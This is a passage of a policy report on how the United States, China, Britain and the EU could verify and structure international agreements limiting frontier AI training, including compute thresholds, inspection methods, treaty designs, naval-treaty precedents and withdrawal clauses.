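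Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the American securities regulator does. Its programme has paid over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering them and their families asylum, though China might see that as encouraging defection. Nobody knows how well these measures would work against a secret state project with a small, loyal staff.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. US-Soviet arms control treaties protected this kind of monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with it, and an AI treaty could do the same. But a government may be unwilling to reveal how it learned of a violation, which makes it harder to convince other countries.

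Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including automated review of a laboratory's code, advance registration of research plans, and auditors who work full time inside the company. The American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. An auditor at an AI laboratory, however, would see the laboratory's newest ideas.

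Scher also suggests checking all training on large, monitored clusters for undeclared algorithms. A secret team might invent a better algorithm with a few chips, but it would risk discovery when it used that algorithm in a big training run. These checks would not stop a team that had its own large secret data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He is unsure how easily countries could verify limits on research.

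### Could they do it without revealing secrets?

The most reassuring checks could also reveal the most to a rival. A rival that obtained a model's weights could run the model, and one that learned how it was trained could build its own model more quickly. Inspectors at a military site might learn what the armed forces use AI for.

China objects to letting outsiders examine weights and training, and the United States would probably refuse too. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said after the September summit, "I'm not looking to open it up." He was explaining why a country with a lead should not share its work with China, so he may not have been ruling out limited inspection.

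American agencies also have secrets to protect. According to Compliance Week, the presidential order of 2 June 2026 calls for a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Officials are unlikely to let China see that test, since it could show which attacks they fear most. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* finds that even access for independent evaluators and security researchers has become entangled with national security. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also describes many agencies with overlapping responsibilities, so an inspection could need several approvals on each side.

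Baker and colleagues propose running the tests on a small group of computers that both sides can secure. It could work like this:

1. The inspecting side supplies and operates the computers.
2. The developer controls the building's exits and every connection to the outside.
3. The developer loads its model, and the inspecting side loads its tests.
4. The computers run the tests, and only a pass or a fail leaves the building.

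A pass or fail is one bit, and a terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so even 10,000 results would amount to only about a billionth of the weights. Reporting only a pass or fail therefore protects weights well, as long as nobody breaks into the computers. But other secrets are much smaller. A valuable training method may fit in a few sentences, and a single "fail" could reveal that an army has a model with a particular ability.

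A bare "fail" also leaves the inspecting side with questions. Human auditors could investigate further, but they would learn more of the developer's secrets and could not forget them. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work, because operators could erase their memory afterwards. Both sides would first have to trust the AI auditor.

The proposed answer for monitoring devices is neutral hardware. Both countries would use the same simple, published design, watch the devices being made and take some apart at random to look for hidden functions. A third party could carry out the checks and would have less reason to steal what it saw, but it would lack the intelligence services of a major power.

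Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. This shows that a company may accept such a test from a friendly government. An American-Chinese version would have to withstand hacking by two major powers, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that existing chips are secure enough for that.

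If engineers can solve the security problems, these proposals answer much of the objection for civilian models. They help less with military data centres, where a government may refuse to install any device that a rival helped design.

### What could they check now?

Close access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. The United States and China could start checking a cap of around 10²⁷ FLOP now if they let inspectors count chips, watch the largest data centres and question staff. This would expose more than sealed devices would, and neither country has offered such access.

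Each government could already check compliance with a duty to test before release by rerunning an agreed set of tests on the other's public models and comparing results. Confirming that a company has also tested the models it uses internally would require secure devices that do not yet exist. Checking compliance with a limit on research would depend mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence, since nobody has a reliable way to detect small experiments.

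*Agreements Have a Clock* shows that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In one worked example, cooperation is sustainable for only 18.9 months. A monitoring device that took almost two years to develop would then arrive too late, so work on it would have to begin before the pause.

Avellar and Grunewald think export controls could be used to test some of these methods. Under the November chip rule, American officials need to know how much computing power foreign data centres rent to Chinese companies, and auditors could practise measuring it. But China objects to that rule and would not regard its enforcement as a neutral test.

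Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects first, then attempts by top experts to break the system, and only then mass production. A joint American-Chinese trial could use one civilian data centre in each country and an open-weight model, so there would be no secret weights to steal. The host would secretly choose days on which to start an undeclared training run or replace the tested model with another, and the visiting inspectors would have to say when this had happened. If they caught all of 30 such violations, they could be 95% confident that their method catches at least 90% of violations of that kind.

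The trial should also count false alarms, because a wrong accusation could wreck a real agreement. During the trial, experts from each country would try to steal a planted file through the monitoring equipment. To test the search for undeclared sites, each government could choose one of its own provinces or states, ask the other to list every data centre there above 10 megawatts, and check the list against its own records.

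## Which forms of agreement could hold all four?

An agreement could start with the United States and China, with all four parties at once, or with whoever is willing. It could also be a broad convention with details to be agreed later, or a set of similar national laws without a treaty. The choice affects who can block an agreement at the start and who can make it fail later.

| Form | Who joins first | What is binding | How others come in | What would break it |
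|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China core | The United States and China | Limits on training, chips and research | Members can buy chips and outsiders cannot | Either power leaves or blocks decisions |
| Treaty of the four | All four | Audits of large training runs, with power to pause them | Later accession | One party fails to ratify, or they dispute an audit |
| Framework convention | Any willing state | General duties, then detailed protocols | Market access and shared benefits | A great power skips the protocol that matters |
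| Matching national laws | Governments that already regulate | Each country's own law | Chip sales to countries with approved rules | A government repeals its law |
| Smaller coalition | The United States and its allies, or mid-sized countries | The members' contract for a joint project | Shared models and computing power | An outsider gets ahead |

### A core of the United States and China

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed proposal, a draft agreement in 15 articles that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30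 days unless the council approved it.

The draft treats training runs according to their size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans them.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which can use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP because the weights of many powerful models are already public and nobody can recall them. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the ban below that level because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and better algorithms will make models more capable for the same number of FLOP.

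Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban. Non-members could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, but they could rent monitored chips in member countries.

Britain would be an ordinary member with no vote on the council, unless the two founders let it join the council. Amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed on them, so Britain could be bound by a change it had never accepted. The draft allows only states to join, so the European Union would need a special clause.

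The council must also agree unanimously to any surprise inspection of a suspected site, so the United States or China could block such an inspection on its own territory. Each could still rely on inspectors at the other's declared sites and on its own intelligence agencies.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same limits but a council of 15. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected countries, and a simple majority can order an inspection. Britain and France would have seats, but so would Russia, and the EU would have none. The United States and China could no longer veto inspections, which makes the inspections stronger but makes either country less likely to join.

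Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful AI and the American lead, could expose secrets, and includes powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, so they sketch a gradual path in which limits come last. The two presidents would first promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments would then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on dangerous systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance.

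The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resemble the early steps of this path. But neither government has promised to announce its training runs, let alone limit them.

### One treaty for all four

The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would suit a group of four better, because it gives every party the same duties and does not stop development. It would work as follows:

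1. The parties' AI safety institutes set a compute threshold and revise it over time.
2. Public evaluators test any model above the threshold at intervals during training, with access to some or all of its internal workings.
3. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and its management of risk.
4. Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much compute they use.
5. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the government makes the developer pause.

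The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Unlike some earlier proposals, it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

The main difficulty is deciding whose tests count. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept its results, so the United States would have to rely on a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model. The proposal does not specify what happens if the institutes disagree. The four could require a second institute to approve each model, but that might give a rival power a veto over a company's product.

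The tests are also weak. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and that Britain's institute has said its tests cannot certify a model as safe. They leave the level of the threshold to further research. Because they suspect that governments may act only after AI has done concrete harm, they want incident reporting to begin before any treaty.

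Britain and the EU would have more influence in a treaty among all four than in an agreement built around the United States and China. But ratifying it could take years if it covered military models.

### A framework convention with later protocols

Under a framework convention, countries first accept general duties and set up institutions, then negotiate protocols, which are further treaties with specific obligations. According to Scholefield and colleagues, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend this form for AI because separate treaties on each issue could fragment the law. Their convention could be precise where governments and scientists agree and general on other points.

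Villalobos and Maas recognise that such a convention could be too broad to achieve much. They would therefore list the planned protocols at the start, set deadlines for negotiating them, and immediately create the body that checks compliance. They suggest market access and shared benefits as incentives to join. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others list nine possible protocols for their own proposed convention.

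The best precedent is the pair of treaties that protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits on harmful chemicals, but governments agreed on limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke warns that AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. He would set limits from the start and leave only the decision of when to relax them for later.

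The climate treaties are a less encouraging precedent. The United States joined the UN's 1992 framework convention but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries and took effect only in 2005. All four could likewise join an AI convention while the United States or China stayed out of the protocol on training.

Still, this form fits the four parties' different procedures well. The convention itself could require countries to report serious incidents. Separate protocols for civilian and military models would let the EU join the first without waiting for its member states to ratify the second. The US Senate could accept one protocol and reject the other without causing the whole agreement to fail.

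### Matching laws without a treaty

Governments could also pass similar laws and check one another's rules later. Belfield describes how national regulation could grow in phases:

- Developers begin by notifying the government of large training runs, and later need its approval.
- They report on their security, then have to meet stricter standards. In September 2024 no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which should usually stop criminal gangs.
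- Data centres report large jobs, and auditors eventually check them.
- Developers share their safety tests, and regulators eventually decide whether they may release a model.

Belfield mentions one way to audit a data centre without seeing what it is computing. The auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer may mean the chip is being used for an undeclared training run.

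In his plan, an international agency would later monitor these national systems, and only countries whose rules it had certified could import advanced chips. This incentive would work for China only if the United States were willing to sell it those chips, and the November 2026 rule on rented computing power goes in the opposite direction.

According to Scholefield and colleagues, Robert Trager and others propose something similar without necessarily using a treaty. An international organisation would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. One model for this organisation is the International Organization for Standardization, whose technical standards influence regulation around the world.

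The four could start aligning their laws quickly, because many relevant laws already exist. For example, deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from one hour under some Chinese rules to 15 days in California. Regulators could bring these deadlines closer together without waiting for their leaders to meet.

But a country can drop its national rules without breaking a promise to another country, as the United States did with President Biden's order four months after Belfield wrote. Belfield expects the full system to take years or decades, and the system depends on frontier models continuing to need huge amounts of compute.

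### A coalition without China, or without both powers

Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. They would agree on a pilot project, expand it if it worked, fold their remaining frontier projects into it, and finally make agreements with adversaries. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to technology companies or to a single state.

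The partnership could include the United States, Britain and many EU countries. China would come last, and by then it might see the project mainly as an attempt to beat China. Belfield calls his joint project "non-adversarial", but China is unlikely to see it that way if the group excludes it and controls its access to chips.

Mid-sized countries could also start a coalition without the United States or China by building frontier models together, as the essay published by the OECD proposes. They would then depend less on American companies and might have more to offer in a later negotiation. But their project would not limit American or Chinese developers, and it would add another competitor to the race.

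Some proposals avoid adding a competitor by giving an international laboratory a monopoly. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would allow only a joint laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP. Such a monopoly requires the United States and China to close or hand over their frontier projects, so a coalition without them could not create it.

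### Could the four share a compute threshold?

| Rule or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Testing, security and incident reports | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶ | Safety plans and incident reports for large developers | In force |
| President Biden's order | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in 2025 |
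| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | 10²⁶ | Federal testing before release | Not passed |
| China's 2023 measures | None | Assessment depends on public use | In force |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Oversight by an international agency | Proposal |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ | Licences for developers | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban | Proposal |
| Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | 10²¹ | International cap | Proposal |

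A duty to report and test models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would be the easiest to agree on. The United States has precedents for it, and China has no compute threshold of its own to give up. The EU could keep its stricter rule at home, since the treaty would set only a minimum.

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not affect the four equally. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time, took 3×10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirtieth of that threshold. Newer Chinese models are probably larger, but Chinese developers generally have less compute, so the threshold would affect American companies first. Senators might call that unfair, while China might object that a lower threshold would be unfair to Chinese companies.

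The threshold would also have to fall as algorithms improved. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review it at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on compute governance, suggest reviewing it as often as every couple of months.

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be easier to check than a lower one, but it would restrict the largest American companies immediately. Colossus 2 could do that much training in under four weeks. The United States might agree that training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP need the other parties' consent, but only if it had already decided to slow down.

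The parties must also agree on how to count compute. Developers now train models in several stages, and researchers disagree about whether to include the later stages or the compute a finished model uses when it runs. If the rule counted only the initial training, a company could stay below the threshold and do the rest of the work afterwards.

### How unequal navies accepted limits

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that rivals can accept unequal limits. It capped the total tonnage of the largest warships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. This gave the three strongest navies a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. The treaty also limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each and named the existing ships each navy had to scrap.

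Japan had wanted 70% of American strength instead of 60%, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages and knew it would settle for less. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. That left Japan strong near home, and Japan also avoided a shipbuilding race it could not afford.

The treaty had no inspectors and relied on each navy to declare its ships and tell the others when it replaced one. Foreign observers could usually notice a large violation because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. A forbidden training run could be harder to notice, since it may last only months and take place in a building full of permitted work.

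The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies competed by building more of them until the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited their number too. A cap on training runs could similarly push AI developers to compete through better algorithms or heavier use of finished models.

Many Japanese officers resented the ratio. In December 1934, after failing to win equality, Japan gave the required two years' notice, which ended the treaty for all five countries at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began work on the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the treaty's size limit.

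The Washington Naval Treaty restrained battleship building for about 14 years, which would be a long time in AI. But China is much further behind the United States in compute than Japan was in battleships, and a ratio based on present holdings, about 7 to 1, would be far more humiliating than the 5 to 3 that Japan accepted. A ratio of 5 to 3 would let China more than quadruple its compute relative to the American total. To get China to accept less, the United States would need to offer something as valuable as the treaty's promise to Japan about fortifications, perhaps an easing of export controls.

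### How a country could leave

Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties. He found that none defined success or ended the restrictions once the parties had achieved it. The terms mostly dealt with a country that wanted to leave early.

| Treaty | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years | Japan ended it in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | North Korea announced its exit in 2003, which many states do not recognise |
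| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | Nobody has left |
| New START | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Twelve months | Nobody has left, but no nuclear power ever joined |
| Paris Agreement | One year, after an initial three years | The United States has left twice |

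(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI agreement, so that members could leave and stay ahead of an outsider that has started to build a frontier data centre. He based the period on the fastest construction so far, although the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

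By his calculation, members are protected from an outsider, but a member that leaves poses a different danger because it already has the chips. If the United States left, an American company could use Colossus 2 to exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within four weeks of the notice period ending. The other members would have the notice period to prepare, but only if inspectors stayed in the data centres until it ended.

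To address this danger, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, disable its large clusters or move them out of its territory under supervision. The United States and China would probably refuse such a condition. The draft's commentary mentions other possibilities, including switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips. The switches would make leaving pointless, but each side would worry that a false alarm or a hacker could trigger them.

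Finke would have the whole agreement last five years, while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If the parties could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He acknowledges that a fixed end date gives developers time to prepare for a new race. But it may help persuade the United States and China to sign, since neither would be giving up frontier development forever.

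### Which obstacles remain

A framework convention has the best chance of including all four, because they could join without first agreeing on limits. The US-China core would do the most to restrain the leading developers, but it is the hardest to start. The two forms could be combined if Washington and Beijing negotiated the convention's strictest protocol between themselves and let others join it later.

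| Form | Obstacles it deals with | Obstacles it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| US-China core | Each power's fear that the other will race; leakage, through control of chips | Approval by the US Senate; protection of secrets; no vote for Britain or the EU |
| Treaty of the four | China's objection to unequal duties; a voice for Britain and the EU | Slow ratification; distrust of each other's tests; chips in other countries |
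| Framework convention | Early disagreement about limits; separate treatment of military AI; exclusion of other countries | Great powers can skip protocols; negotiations may be slower than AI |
| Matching national laws | Slow ratification; the need for new institutions | Repeal; no legal claim against other countries; secret and military projects |
| Smaller coalition | The refusal of one or both great powers to join; the cost of frontier development | No limits on those outside; a possible race between blocs |
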